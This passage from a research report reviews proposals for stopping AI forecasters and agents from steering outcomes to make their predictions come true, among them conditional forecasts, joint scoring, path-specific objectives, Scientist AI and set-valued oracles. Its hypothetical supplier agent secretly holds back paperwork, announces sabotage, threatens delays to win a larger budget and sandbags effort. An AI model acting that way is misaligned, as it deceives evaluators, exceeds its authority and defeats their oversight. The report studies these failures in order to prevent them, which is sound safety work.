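This design doesn't help with the supplier example. The delay comes from the missing paperwork, so it happens whether or not anyone reads the warning. When its answer is erased, an agent that holds back the paperwork and forecasts 0.95 has an expected loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 if it leaves the paperwork alone and honestly forecasts 0.2. The design assumes that a system can affect the world only through its answers, and an agent with access to files and email breaks that assumption.

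To extend the design to agents, an evaluator would have to erase actions too. She could occasionally block the agent's access to the paperwork after it makes a forecast, and score the forecast only when she does. The agent would then do best to forecast 0.2 for the supplier. It would also do best to forecast 0.2 for the report, since a blocked agent can't write it. That figure would be useless to a manager who wants to know whether she will have a report on Friday.

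Erasures can also do a lot of harm. If they keep the evaluator from seeing one outage warning in twenty, the system goes unrepaired on those occasions, and its chance of failing is 0.9 instead of 0.05. That adds about four failures for every hundred warnings.

Holtman (2021) proposes a version that avoids this problem in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. His system learns a model of the world and then makes an altered copy, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It looks for the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one, so people can read every warning. Holtman points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that people will prove wrong by acting on them.

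The drawback is that the system has no direct record of what people do when they see a blank screen, because the screen is never blank in the real world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures provide that record, and Holtman compares them to a learning agent's exploratory actions. As a substitute, he suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, an evaluator might look at how often systems failed on days when the agent reported only on the payroll. This could work if those days were otherwise similar. But if the model is wrong about unrepaired systems, nobody will find out, because the evaluator repairs every system the agent warns her about.

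### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) writes that Bengio, Fornasiere and colleagues have suggested asking AI systems only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event is if nobody sees the answer. He objects that the person asking knows she will read the answer, and reading it makes the assumption false. If the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, he says, the answer "describes the wrong world".

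An investor who reads a forecast of 6 for one of the fictional companies wants to know what it will actually earn, which is 7.8. She could correct the forecast herself if she knew how other investors would react, but that is much of what she needed the oracle to tell her. Heitzig therefore prefers to ask what will happen once someone has read the answer, and he handles multiple fixed points by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

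His objection is much weaker for the outage. The evaluator is deciding whether to repair the system, so she wants to know what will happen if she doesn't. The warning is meant to prevent that outcome, so it doesn't matter that she will never see it. A forecast that took her reaction into account would give her less information. As we saw, the self-consistent forecast for the outage can be 0.46, which leads to half-hearted repairs.

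So a counterfactual answer helps someone who can choose between the two worlds but misleads someone who has to plan for the one that will occur. An evaluator often has to do both. She has to decide whether to chase the supplier and tell her customers when the goods will arrive.

### Scoring conditional beliefs

The evaluator can get both answers by asking what will happen under each possible action. The accuracy test then applies to her conditional beliefs, and influence passes if it makes none of them less accurate.

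The table below applies this test to the three examples. It assumes that the evaluator would have given each event a 0.3 chance before the agent spoke. It also assumes that the agent's promise leaves her believing the report has a 0.2 chance without the agent's work, and that she gives a repaired system a 0.1 chance of failing.

| Example | Condition | Actual chance | Belief afterwards | Loss before | Loss after |
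|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The agent leaves the paperwork alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Supplier | The agent holds it back | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Report | The agent does no work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Report | The agent does the work | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Outage | Nobody repairs the system | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Outage | The evaluator has it repaired | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

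Only the supplier agent makes one of her beliefs worse. She doesn't know it is interfering, so when she hears its warning she concludes that the supplier, left to itself, has a 0.9 chance of being late, which is badly wrong. The report agent's promise passes because the agent never suggested the report would appear without its work. The outage warning also passes, because her repair doesn't change what would have happened to an unrepaired system.

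This is the first test so far that classifies all three examples correctly without assuming in advance what the agent was allowed to do. It also requires less work from the tester than scoring every proposition the evaluator could form. A tester who has never thought about customs forms can still ask what the evaluator believes would happen if the agent did nothing. However, an agent could exploit that wording by neglecting its duties.

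Zezulka and Genin recommend conditional forecasts, which they call projections, for similar reasons. They argue that an ordinary statistical forecast mixes the results of different actions with a guess about which action people will take. If an agent thinks the evaluator has a 50% chance of repairing the system, its ordinary forecast of failure is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. That figure is right on average, but the chance of failure is 0.9 without the repair and 0.05 with it. They think such a forecast means "if you proceed as usual", which is useful to gamblers and insurers but not to someone deciding how to proceed.

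Projections also let people with different aims use the same figures. A manager who can't tolerate any outage and a manager who wants to save on repairs could both accept 0.9 and 0.05 and argue about whether the repair is worth its price. If the agent had adjusted its forecast to produce the outcome it thought best, they would have no neutral figures to argue from.

### When a correct conditional forecast exists

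Conditional forecasts can also be correct where no ordinary forecast is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified Covid epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing always leads to few cases, and its absence always leads to many. A forecast above one half prevents the outbreak it predicts, and any other forecast allows one, so every ordinary forecast is wrong.

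Now suppose the forecaster says that there will certainly be many cases without distancing and certainly few with it. Policymakers choose distancing, and cases stay low. Both statements are correct, and they would have been correct whatever the policymakers had chosen. Forecasting the outcome of each choice also helps the evaluator who repairs a system whenever its predicted risk reaches one half. No single forecast can be right for her, but a forecaster can correctly tell her that the risk is 0.9 if she leaves the system alone and 0.05 if she repairs it.

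Boeken and colleagues call an outcome "forecast-invariant", given an action, if its probability under that action doesn't depend on the forecast. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. If this holds, the right-hand side is the only correct forecast.

Their main theorem assumes we know which things can influence which, but not how strongly or in what direction. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist exactly when the action blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome. The action does this, for example, if the forecast affects the outcome only by affecting the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If another connection remains open, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but for some strengths and directions of the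 same influences, none will exist.

Whether the action blocks every other route depends on how finely we describe the action. Zezulka and Genin give two medical cases in which it might not. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent and treat her less carefully. A patient who overhears a grim forecast might be so alarmed that he responds badly to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small if the people who use the forecasts don't also provide the treatment, and if nobody passes the forecasts on carelessly.

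An AI agent that both forecasts and acts fails their first condition. Suppose it tells the evaluator that there is a 0.9 chance of a delay even if it chases up the supplier. It then makes so little effort that the chance is 0.9, when a proper effort would have cut it to 0.05. Her belief about what happens "if the agent chases the supplier" is accurate, but only because the agent has steered the result of its own work. To expose this, she would need to ask what a competent effort would achieve, and the agent may be the only one she can ask.

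### The condition that nobody observes

The evaluator can check only one of the two beliefs against what happens. If she repairs the system, she never finds out whether it would have failed without the repair. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that have no chance of being taken.

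This lets a forecaster lie about the action it steers people away from. In the earlier two-supplier example of Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, the agent understated the better supplier's chances and the evaluator never found out.

Boeken and colleagues prove that even if the outcome is forecast-invariant, scores such as the Brier loss can't guarantee a correct forecast for the action that people actually take. People might respond to any nearly correct set of forecasts by choosing the action whose result is harder to predict. A forecaster could then get a better score by making all its forecasts wrong enough to push people towards the easier action. It would lose a little accuracy on that action but gain more because the result is easier to predict.

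The supplier agent chooses the observed condition even more directly, because it decides what happens to the paperwork. Once the agent has held back the form, the evaluator can see only that the delivery was late. She can't check the belief the agent has corrupted, which is about what the supplier would have done on its own.

She could check it by sometimes sending the paperwork herself instead of relying on the agent. Suppose she does this after five warnings that each give a 0.9 chance of delay. If the warnings are right about the suppliers, there is a 92% probability that at least four of the five deliveries will be late. If each supplier actually has a 0.2 chance of being late, that probability is less than 1%. She must choose at random which deliveries to take over, and the agent mustn't know her choice before it makes its forecast. Otherwise it could give honest forecasts for those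 deliveries and sabotage the rest.

Boeken and colleagues suggest a score for repeated cases like these. It estimates the gap between the forecast and the actual chance, and leaves out the noise, so that a forecaster gains nothing by choosing a more predictable outcome. For a group of n cases with the same action and the same forecast f, in which a proportion m of the events happened, the estimate is

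(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction accounts for chance variation in a small sample. If one of the evaluator's five deliveries is late, the estimate is 0.7² − 0.16/4 = 0.45, close to the true gap of 0.49. The method needs at least two cases of each action taken, and it can't correct a forecast about an action that nobody takes.

An evaluator can also estimate such chances from old records, without blocking anything. Zezulka and Genin think recent statistical methods make this feasible even for individual cases, but the methods assume that the records include whatever influenced both the action and the outcome. The methods also work poorly for interventions nobody has tried. If an agent has handled every delivery since the records began, an evaluator can't learn from them how suppliers perform without it.

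### Sabotage announced in advance

Even if the evaluator could check every conditional belief, an agent could ruin the delivery and still pass the test. It would only have to tell her, "If I send this form, there is a 0.2 chance of a delay. I am going to hold it back, which raises the chance to 0.95."

If she believes this, her loss is 0.16 for the case where the agent sends the form and just under 0.05 for the case where it doesn't, both lower than before the agent spoke. Her beliefs about the supplier are correct, and she knows who is to blame. The losses are nearly the same as for the report, where the agent also explained what would happen with and without its action and then took it.

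The announced sabotage passes the test because the test measures whether the evaluator understands the consequences of each action, not whether the agent was entitled to choose between the actions. An agent that holds back the form has no authority to decide whether the delivery is late, and making the evaluator's beliefs more accurate can't give it that authority.

The announcement still helps her if she can intervene in time. But an agent could use accurate conditional statements as threats, for instance by telling her that deliveries will be late unless she gives it a larger budget.

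### Ignoring some of an agent's effects

The tests so far measure an agent's influence after it has acted. A developer could instead build the same comparison into the agent's training. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for the effects its actions have on its goal through acceptable causal paths.

They start by marking some parts of the world as "delicate". These are things for which it is hard to write down a suitable reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing them. Their examples include a person's political beliefs and the market price of an asset, where deliberate influence may be illegal. The developer then chooses a default action, d, and scores every other action, a, by

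U(a, Z(d)),

where U is the agent's total reward and Z(d) is the state the delicate part of the world would have been in under the default action. Whatever the agent does to the delicate part, the calculation uses Z(d) instead, so it gains nothing by changing it.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent trained by the new method evaluates each action as though the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short way. The aim is for the agent to adapt to changes in the world without having a reason to cause them.

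In the supplier example, a developer would mark the delivery as delicate and score the forecast against the 0.2 chance of a delay if the agent sent the form. The agent would receive a penalty of 0.65 for a forecast of 0.9 whether or not it sent the form, and its best forecast would be 0.2. For the outage, the developer would score the warning as though nobody had acted on it. For the report, the developer would have to leave the outcome unmarked, or the agent would lose its incentive to do the work. The method handles all three examples only if someone first lists which outcomes the agent may change to make its statements true.

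What the developer marks as delicate affects what the agent gets credit for. If the developer marked the evaluator's beliefs as delicate but not the delivery, an agent rewarded for her accuracy would get no credit for teaching her, even though teaching her is the legitimate way to earn that reward.

Choosing a default action raises the problem of the unsent form again. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled approach is to take the default from a policy the developer already trusts and simulate what would have happened under it. If that is impossible, the developer can use a rule of thumb for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume that it stays the same.

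They tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where recommendations gradually change what readers like. They marked readers' interests as delicate but let the system build up readers' loyalty. Across 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and the version based on a trusted policy did slightly better than the others. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which rotates learners between copies of the site, reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end.

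None of the versions stopped the drift, because readers on this site become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing an agent's incentive to change something is therefore safe only if that thing is unlikely to be harmed by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit that it seems hard to prove. The method also wouldn't stop an agent from holding back the paperwork to favour a rival supplier, because it removes only one motive for the delay.

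When an agent's actions have effects over several steps, experiments alone can't separate the reward that came through the delicate state from the rest. Developers also need a simulator or further assumptions. The news site was a simulation, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened otherwise, but an office that deals with real suppliers can't do this as easily.

### What a fully informed evaluator would believe

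Tarsney's standard is what the evaluator would believe after seeing all the available and relevant information. As we saw, it does no better than accuracy if we ask only whether the delivery will be late. But a fully informed evaluator would also know why, including that the agent has the form and that the supplier has a 0.2 chance of being late when nobody interferes.

The warning moved her belief about the supplier's reliability from 0.3 to 0.9, away from the 0.2 she would hold if informed, so it is deceptive by this standard. The report agent's promise is acceptable, because she would still expect the report if she knew everything about how the agent was producing it. The outage warning is also acceptable, as long as we ask what she would have believed at the time or what she would believe about an unrepaired system.

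This matches the results for conditional beliefs, and for the same reason. Both tests succeed when the question is about causes and fail when it is only about the outcome. Tarsney's standard doesn't determine which question to use, because under it a statement is deceptive relative to a particular question. Applying the standard may still lead a tester to better questions, since anyone listing the relevant information about a late delivery will probably want to know where the paperwork went.

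The word "available" creates a loophole. If the agent shredded the form and deleted its own records, the evaluator could not find out what happened, however much she studied. The standard would then have to count everything the agent knew as available to her, even if no trace of it survives.

Announced sabotage also passes this test. An agent that tells the evaluator everything has already put her in the informed position, where she believes what she should. To condemn the sabotage, we would have to ask instead whether the informed evaluator would let the agent go ahead. She would probably refuse, because she wants the delivery on time and never gave the agent permission to delay it. Her refusal wouldn't show that any of her beliefs were wrong.

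## Removing the incentive to choose the outcome

An evaluator who has to tell her customers when the goods will arrive needs to know what will happen, including any effect of the forecast itself. Some researchers therefore still ask the forecaster what will happen, but change how they train or score it so that it gains nothing by preferring one outcome to another. Most of their work concerns systems that only answer questions, and it is less clear how it can help with an agent that also acts.

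### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

If announcing a probability p gives an event the chance f(p), the expected Brier loss changes with p at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term comes from the forecast's error, and the second from the forecast's effect on the event, which can make the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster that accounted for both would reach the performatively optimal forecast, which is 0.833 for the biased coin.

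Ordinary training uses only the first term. The algorithm issues a forecast, observes what happens and moves the forecast slightly towards it, as though the forecast had not affected the result. The first term is zero only when p = f(p), so if this process converges, it converges to a fixed point, which is 0.75 for the coin. Oesterheld and colleagues think that such training could be safer, because the forecasts are honest and the system doesn't choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal.

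A developer can also retrain in larger steps, replacing each forecast with the chance of the event that it produced. This converges if a change in the forecast always changes the event's chance by a smaller amount. That condition only just holds in the version of the outage example where the evaluator spends more on repairs when the warning is more serious. A forecast of 0.9 cuts the chance of failure to 0.05, a forecast of 0.05 raises it to 0.85, and the forecasts take 38 rounds to get within 0.05 of the fixed point at 0.46. A developer who moves each forecast only halfway towards the new chance gets that close in one round.

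Oesterheld and colleagues find two other methods that give a similar result. One is no-regret learning, which compares a forecaster with the best possible rival. The rival knows each forecast and the chance that resulted from it, but its own forecasts don't affect events. The forecaster's average regret, or shortfall against this rival, shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does. The other method is a prediction market in which each trader has only a small weight. Such a trader can hardly move the price, so it has to take the event's chance more or less as given, and the market's forecast is close to a fixed point as a result.

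The fixed point can still be a bad one. In the bank example, whether retraining ends at a 10% or a 90% chance of a run depends on where it happens to start. The difference matters to the bank's customers, but the AI's training doesn't favor either outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such an AI only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. The outage example has a single fixed point, but not a desirable one. Training reliably leads to a forecast of 0.46, which leaves the system much less safe than a warning of 0.9 would.

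The choice of training method can also bring the incentive back. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train agents, try different outputs and reinforce those that score well. A forecast that made its own outcome predictable would score well, so these methods respond to both terms of the formula. Searching for the training settings that give the best total score has the same effect, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training. A model trained only on historical data might still choose its forecasts by working out which would score best. Once people started acting on those forecasts, that calculation would include the forecasts' influence on the outcome.

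### Scoring forecasters against each other

Competition could make influence worthless even to a forecaster that understands it perfectly. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson has two or more predictors forecast the result of each action open to the evaluator. She acts, the outcome occurs, and each predictor receives its own ordinary score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − the average of s(pⱼ, o) over the other predictors j.

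Here o is the outcome, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action she took, and s is a strictly proper score such as the log score. The scores always add up to zero. If a predictor pushes her towards an action with an easily predicted result, its ordinary score rises, but so do its rivals' scores, and the difference stays the same.

In the example of two suppliers with chances of 0.5 and 0.25 of delivering on time, a single agent gained by understating the better supplier's chances. Now suppose the evaluator asks two agents, takes the more favourable forecast for each supplier, and hires whichever then looks better.

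- If both agents are honest, she hires the first supplier and each agent scores zero.
- If one agent gives the first supplier a chance of 0.2, the other's forecast of 0.5 still stands. She hires the first supplier anyway, and the liar scores 0.22 less than its rival.
- If both understate the first supplier's chances in this way, she hires the second and they tie. But either agent could now tell the truth about the first supplier, get it hired and win by 0.22.
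- If both give the second supplier a chance of 0.9, she hires it and they tie again. Either agent could switch to the true figure of 0.25 without changing her decision, and win by 1.19.

Only the first case is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own forecasts. Hudson proves more generally that, with at least two predictors who know the true chances, in every equilibrium the evaluator takes the action she would most prefer if she knew those chances, and every predictor forecasts that action honestly. This is how zero-sum scoring avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem.

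A second theorem shows that any symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, must be zero-sum to give this guarantee. Symmetry is useful because the designer doesn't have to say in advance how good each outcome is. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident, so a developer who wants them has to build them in.

The guarantee is weaker for actions nobody takes. A predictor neither gains nor loses by distorting its forecasts for those actions, unless the distortion is so large that a rival could gain by getting the action chosen. The evaluator can fix this by sometimes choosing an action at random, and she only needs to randomize among actions she would be willing to take.

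The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant. If a predictor says he won't enjoy one of them, he may go there anyway and order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. He could avoid this by asking about individual dishes. That makes the list long, but he can search it efficiently by repeatedly splitting it in half.

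### What happened in the toy experiment

Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take an action the better its forecast outcomes were by those preferences. The training deliberately let the predictors learn from how their forecasts affected the user's choice.

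Predictors trained without the zero-sum score became very accurate about whichever action the user took, more so than predictors trained with it. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's utility stopped improving at about the time of that drop, while under zero-sum training it continued to rise. An evaluator who checked only the forecasts she could compare with results would have picked the predictors that left her worse off.

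The problem was self-reinforcing. If a forecast for some action was badly wrong, the predictor did better by steering the user away from that action than by correcting the forecast. Once the user stopped taking the action, nothing in training corrected the error.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Having each predictor compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence from the training signal. Using two slightly different versions of the same model worked faster and left the user better off, perhaps because the user then tried a wider range of actions. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictors and the way of combining forecasts. The experiment used a toy environment built to reward steering, and Hudson lists tests on real data as a next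 step.

The theory also assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. Suppose instead that two agents know the first supplier has a 0.5 chance of delivering on time, but only one knows that the second supplier has a 0.25 chance, while the other thinks it is 0.4. The evaluator averages their forecasts, which is safe under Hudson's assumptions.

If both agents report what they believe, she hires the first supplier and they tie. But the better-informed agent can instead report a chance of 0.1 for the first supplier. The average for that supplier then falls to 0.3, just below the second supplier's 0.325, so she hires the second. The agent's expected Brier loss is then 0.0225 lower than its rival's, because it knows more about the supplier she hired. Private knowledge therefore brings back the incentive to choose the outcome. The slightly different versions in the experiment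 disagreed about the probabilities and stayed honest, which is encouraging, but they were versions of one model and neither had real private knowledge.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design the whole training process so that a predictor can learn what its forecasts would cause without being rewarded for causing it. In their design, called Scientist AI, the predictor estimates probabilities, and a separate layer of ordinary code, the scaffold, selects which estimates to release.

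The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Most are of somebody claiming something, and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations are recorded as facts. The claims of the Flat Earth Society, for example, are recorded as things the society has said. This is meant to let the predictor explain what people say without copying their goals. Its target is the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from those records and a broad starting assumption.

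The most important requirement here is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on future results. It also rules out choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after release, as a hospital does when it keeps the model with the best record on its own patients. The predictor may still learn to forecast what its answers would cause.

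Bengio and colleagues state the requirement formally as a symmetry. If swapping some possible futures would leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces any chance of moving up between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true chance. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor with a goal could steer the number wherever it wanted. A predictor that obeyed the symmetry couldn't steer towards +10, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. But it could still steer towards zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. They acknowledge that the formal requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

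This design treats releasing a forecast as an intervention. The predictor has to answer questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the newspaper prints 0.9?", and printing the figure may change its predictions about the future but not about the past. The results of a release can be added to the records for a later round of training, but not the current one. If those records include the forecast and what people did about it, the later predictor can treat both as part of the cause of what happened. This should help it avoid the mistake of Captain Deployment, who took the crimes her own patrols recorded as proof that the forecasts were good.

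The scaffold then looks for a forecast that will still be correct after its release. If there are several, choosing among them still means choosing the outcome, so the scaffold uses a rule that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that rule would presumably select 0.1. If no forecast would remain correct, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. A guardrail also withholds any forecast that would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

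### How far the safety argument reaches

Even with the right target, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident along the way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. They group untrained predictors so that those in each group are about equally far from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

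The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on C and R being small. The paper argues that R should be small because serious harm would take many errors that all point the same way. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real errors aren't independent, as the paper acknowledges, and its authors can't calculate C or R in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

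The argument also requires neutral records and starting assumptions, and a guardrail that would be adequate if its probabilities were ideal. The case for accuracy assumes plenty of data and computing power. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not report building one.

Critics might object that any capable predictor will learn to make the world more predictable, since that would reduce its errors. Bengio and colleagues answer that the records are fixed during training, so changing the world would not help it. A second objection is that training might still produce a hidden optimiser with goals of its own. They answer that such an optimiser would have to make many coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C and R. A third objection is that a predictor may have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Their partial solution is to make the predictor state intermediate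 claims whose probabilities feed into the answer, but they concede that some of its knowledge may not be expressible in words.

The focus on large, coordinated harms is the weakest point for the examples in this report's first section. One false statement is enough to mislead an evaluator about a supplier, and the bound provides little assurance about harms that small.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig thinks that even an audited choice among correct forecasts leaves more discretion than necessary. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that nobody has to choose.

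He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. An answer of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate once given, though 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different answer would lead away from it. If she gets no answer, her chance of success is 0.4.

It isn't enough to ask for a set that contains the chance it produces. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test, so the system would still have to pick one, and the whole range from 0 to 1 passes trivially. Heitzig asks for more. A reader may settle on any part of the set and act on that, or ignore the answer altogether. The set must contain every chance that could result, and nothing else. In symbols,

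C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if people act on the part C′. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest such set, because a larger set always allows at least as many reactions.

To find the smallest set, one starts with no answer and adds each chance that results. With no answer, the founder's chance is 0.4, so 0.4 is added first. Announcing 0.4 would lower her chance to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and so on towards 0.1. In Heitzig's calculation, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because 0.4 is below the unstable value, and reactions from there only lower her chance.

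Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest set that satisfies the equation and contains 0.4 and all three self-fulfilling answers. This set runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Both sets follow from a rule, but someone has to choose the rule, and he calls this a real modelling decision.

The decision matters to the founder. In his model, she reacts to the midpoint of the range she hears, and uncertainty pulls her chance back towards 0.4. His formula gives these results:

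| What the system announces | Her chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The smallest set | 0.22 |
| The even-handed set | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

The smallest set is correct, and the system has no discretion over it, yet hearing it nearly halves her chance of success. Hearing the even-handed set leaves her chance about the same as if she hadn't asked. Removing the system's discretion prevents it from choosing an outcome for its own ends, but doesn't protect her from a bad outcome.

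Sets can also leave out what the evaluator most needs to know. Suppose that in the outage example the system may report only intervals, and that the evaluator reacts to an interval as she would to some figure inside it. Without a warning the chance of failure is 0.9, and a warning of 0.9 lowers it to 0.05, so the interval must run from 0.05 to 0.9. That interval is correct and includes the right figures for a repaired and an unrepaired system, but it doesn't show which figure goes with which action, whereas a pair of conditional forecasts would.

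Heitzig presents his proposal as an addition to Scientist AI, where the rule could replace the scaffold's choice among correct forecasts. The predictor would still estimate single probabilities, which can be checked with ordinary scores. He leaves open how to learn the reactions to answers the system never gives, which is difficult because only the published answer can be compared with a real outcome.

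### An agent that forecasts and acts

These methods all limit what a system can gain through its forecasts. The supplier agent can also change the outcome through the paperwork, which it controls.

Training that ignores the forecast's influence doesn't stop the agent from using its control over the outcome. The correct forecast of a delay is 0.2 if the agent sends the form and 0.95 if it holds the form back. Both are fixed points, and the agent's actions determine which one its forecasts settle on. If a developer trains the forecasts on outcomes but gives the actions no credit for accuracy, the agent has no reason to delay a delivery to make its forecasts more accurate. But if the developer trains the whole agent by reinforcement learning and counts accuracy in the reward, holding back the form earns a higher reward, so training reinforces it.

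Zero-sum scoring can make the problem worse. Suppose a second agent also forecasts the delivery but doesn't know about the sabotage. If the first agent sends the form, both forecast 0.2 and tie. If it secretly holds the form back and forecasts 0.95, its expected Brier loss is about 0.05 and its rival's is 0.61, so it wins by 0.56. When the agent was scored alone, the same sabotage reduced its loss by only 0.11. Zero-sum scoring rewards an agent for knowing what others don't, and an agent can always create such knowledge by acting in secret. The remedy works only if each forecaster knows what the others are doing.

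A prediction market with many small traders has the same weakness. The traders who moved the price of Bitcoin at the last second didn't need much influence over the market's forecast, because they could change the outcome itself.

A set-valued answer stops the supplier agent from choosing what to report, but the agent can still choose the facts that determine the report. If it has decided to hold back the form whatever anyone believes, the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Heitzig's set then shrinks to the single figure 0.95, which is correct.

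Scientist AI avoids the problem by keeping the predictor from acting to change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that this makes a larger system safe. They note that a scaffold may call on an untrusted agent, and the whole system can then pursue goals even though the predictor has none. They leave the safety of such systems to future work.

Their guardrail could still help. If the agent must submit its actions for approval and someone has listed late deliveries as a harm, the guardrail would block the agent from destroying the form, because the predictor would estimate that doing so raises the chance of a delay from 0.2 to 0.95. But the guardrail compares acting with abstaining, so it would measure no added risk if the agent delayed the delivery by never sending the form. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a conservative default action for such comparisons. Here the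 default would have to be sending the form, so someone must first specify the agent's duties.

### When the reward is approval or task success

Even if a developer removes accuracy from the reward, the evaluator's approval may bring it back. Suppose she rates the agent highly whenever one of its warnings about a delay comes true, because she is glad to have known. An honest agent that warned her about every supplier like this one would get that rating 20% of the time, while an agent that held back the paperwork would get it 95% of the time. Her ratings would reward accuracy without anyone having designed them to, and none of the methods above changes how she rates.

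Oesterheld and colleagues point out that decoupled approval, a method for training agents on human feedback, resembles training that ignores a forecast's influence. The agent takes one action and independently picks another to ask the evaluator about, and it learns only from her answer about the second. The action it takes therefore gets no credit for distorting her judgement. This could help in the supplier example, since she would presumably say no if the agent asked whether to hold back the form. But she has to understand the question. If the agent asked whether to "wait for the final version of the form", she might say yes.

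Rewards for task success create other motives for choosing the outcome. Suppose a company rewards an agent for cutting the cost of supplies, but the evaluator is loyal to an expensive supplier. If the agent correctly forecasts a late delivery, she might switch to a cheaper one. The agent would then have a reason to cause the delay even with no incentive to be accurate, because the delay would lead her to believe that the supplier is unreliable.

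As with Farquhar and colleagues' method, the developer still has to decide which outcomes the agent may pursue and by what means, because a scoring rule for forecasts can't determine either.

The evaluator might do better to get her forecasts from a separate system that has no stake in the deliveries. She could ask it how likely a delay is if the agent sends the form, and how likely if it doesn't. But its answers would be only as good as its information about the agent. If it didn't know about the sabotage, it would forecast a 0.2 chance of a delay, with an expected loss of 0.61. The supplier agent's own warning of 0.9 would have an expected loss of 0.05, so an evaluator who compared their records would trust the agent responsible for the sabotage.
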